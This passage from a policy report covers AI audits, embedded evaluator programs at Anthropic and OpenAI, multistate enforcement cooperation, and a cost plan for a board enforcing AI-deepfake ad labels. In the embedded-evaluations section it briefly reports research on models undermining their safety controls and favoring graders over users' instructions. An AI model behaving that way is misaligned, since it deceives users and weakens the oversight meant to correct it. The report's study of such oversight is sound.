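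Auditors paid by the company they examine have a reason to go easy on it, and they see only the data it gives them. A legislature could reduce both problems by having the agency assign auditors and requiring them to tell the agency when data is missing. Agency staff could then repeat a few randomly chosen audits, though the agency would still need someone with the skills to do that.

In late 2026 two AI companies tested a form of this on themselves. Six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, began working inside Anthropic with company equipment and access to internal tools. METR will publish its results, though Anthropic can require it to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists what the company thinks evaluators need,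 including expertise in how tests go wrong and no equity in the company they examine. A legislature could start from that list when writing conditions for a license.

OpenAI followed in November with four groups, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo has six people there for four months, studying whether models try to undermine their own safety controls. Transluce has six weeks to review the company's internal tests, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the arrangement appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that chief executive Sam Altman had promised. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) agrees that it falls short but credits the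 company for voluntarily bringing in credible partners.

Outside access has produced useful findings. Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI showed that models can increasingly favor their grader's preferences over users' instructions as training progresses. A campaign board could not have discovered this by itself. But the access is voluntary, the companies chose the evaluators, and either company could end it. Evaluators are also scarce, as METR's presence at both companies suggests.

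According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), OpenAI agreed to let Apollo publicly describe the conditions and limits of its work. State law should require every licensed auditor to publish such a statement, so that an agency with no machine learning expert could at least see which records an auditor had asked for and not received.

### Sharing experts and cases between states

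Twelve privacy regulators from 11 states belong to the Consortium of Privacy Regulators, which Vermont joined in August 2026. They meet regularly, share expertise and coordinate investigations under laws that grant similar basic rights. In September 2025, three of the states started a joint investigation of businesses that ignored browser signals asking them not to sell personal data, according to Crowell & Moring's *No Opt-Out for State Data Privacy Compliance* (2025). The largest result CalPrivacy lists, a $12.75 million penalty against General Motors, came from cooperation within California among CalPrivacy, the attorney general and district attorneys.

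Joint action by attorneys general has produced far larger sums. ABC News' *Meta settles with states in landmark social media addiction trial* (2026) reports that a bipartisan group of 52 attorneys general settled with Meta in August 2026 over children's use of Instagram and Facebook. News From The States' *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B* (2026) gives a slightly lower total than the $18 billion in Levy's account. The terms include a default limit of two hours a day for users under 18, but the deal still needed a court's approval when the states announced it.

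The eight states that sued OpenAI in October shared a legal team, and Bernard and Hendrix found large identical passages in the states' complaints. Sharing a team reduces the work of preparing eight cases. But the states filed separately, so nine state courts, including the one hearing Florida's earlier suit, will consider many of the same claims.

Some cooperation produces advice instead of cases. The attorneys general of North Carolina and Utah lead a bipartisan AI Task Force that identifies new problems, develops safeguards for developers and helps states coordinate their responses, according to the Attorney General Alliance's *AI Task Force*. The description lists no enforcement results. The Utah Attorney General announced that the task force began in partnership with OpenAI and Microsoft, which know the technology but which states may later have to investigate.

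Campaign boards could share a forensic analyst in the same way. If an analyst costs $150,000 a year and works 1,600 hours, eight boards could each have 200 hours for $18,750. But all eight would want the analyst in October, so the plan would work better among boards in states with different election dates, or with big city elections in odd years.

### A plan for a board of 30

Imagine a board with 30 staff, five of them enforcement lawyers, and 600 complaints a year. Its legislature passes a law requiring a label on realistic AI-made depictions of candidates in paid advertisements during the 60 days before an election. The plan assumes:

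- 40 AI complaints in an election year. Colorado had three known complaints by late November 2026, so this allows for considerable growth.
- Three hours to read each complaint. Staff reject 15 because they concern obvious satire, an advertisement outside the law or no identifiable advertiser.
- 12 hours for each of 17 cases that depend only on the label.
- 40 hours for each of five cases that the advertiser's records settle.
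- 150 hours for each of three cases that go to a hearing.
- 150 hours a year for training, standard letters and guidance.
- An outside expert at $300 an hour, who spends 15 hours examining each of four files and 10 hours on testimony for each hearing.
- $147,500 a year for a lawyer, the figure implied by the Texas commission's 2025 estimate, and 1,600 working hours.
- $10,000 a year for two detection tools.

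The total is 1,124 hours. The new law would add only 7 percent to the number of complaints but use 14 percent of the five lawyers' time. Two other versions show how sensitive the plan is to its assumptions. One triples the complaints. The other keeps 40 complaints but assumes that realistic fakes become common, so 10 cases go to a hearing and only 10 depend on the label alone.

| | Expected year | Three times the complaints | More realistic fakes |
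|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints | 40 | 120 | 40 |
| Hearings | 3 | 9 | 10 |
| Staff hours | 1,124 | 3,072 | 2,090 |
| Lawyers needed | 0.7 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| Outside expert | $27,000 | $81,000 | $79,500 |
| Total cost, with detection tools | $141,000 | $374,000 | $282,000 |

The board should therefore ask for one more lawyer, preferably one who knows the First Amendment. It should not hire a technologist for this law alone, because in the expected year it needs only 90 hours of expert time, about 6 percent of a full-time post, and it can buy or share that. Hiring a technologist would make sense if that person also searched the board's campaign finance data.

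Timing is harder to fix than cost. If four fifths of the reading and label work arrives in the last 60 days, it will take about 30 hours a week, nearly one lawyer's whole working week. The board should clear that lawyer's other cases by August and use a short timetable for labels:

1. On the day after a complaint arrives, staff save a copy of the advertisement and write to the advertiser.
2. By day 3, the advertiser answers and hands over its records.
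3. By day 5, a lawyer compares the label with the rule, and the board publishes a finding if the label is the only dispute.
4. By day 7, if the advertiser has not corrected the label, the attorney general or the candidate can ask a court for an order.
5. After the election, the board imposes the fine and hears the harder cases.

An advertisement released on the final weekend would still escape any finding before the vote.

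The board also has to decide which duties to accept:

| Duty | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Checking that a label is present, large enough and long enough | Accept | Staff can do it from a saved copy |
| Punishing advertisers who keep no records | Accept | It resembles existing bookkeeping rules |
| Proving AI use when the advertiser denies it | Accept, with an outside expert | A few cases a year are affordable |
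| Tracing an anonymous distributor | Refer to the attorney general | It may take court orders against companies in other states |
| Prosecuting intentional deception as a crime | Refer to a district attorney | It requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt |
| Scanning every political advertisement | Refuse | Most of those flagged could be genuine |
| Ordering platforms to remove videos | Refuse | Federal law protects the platforms |
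| Checking hiring tools or AI developers' safety documents | Refuse | The board has neither the records nor the skills |

The law should require the attorney general to accept or decline the board's referrals within a fixed time, perhaps five days when an election is near and 60 days otherwise, and should let the board hire its own lawyer if the attorney general declines. While a bill is still in committee, the board has to object to any duties it wants to refuse and attach the cost table, because it can't lawfully ignore a duty once the legislature has passed it.
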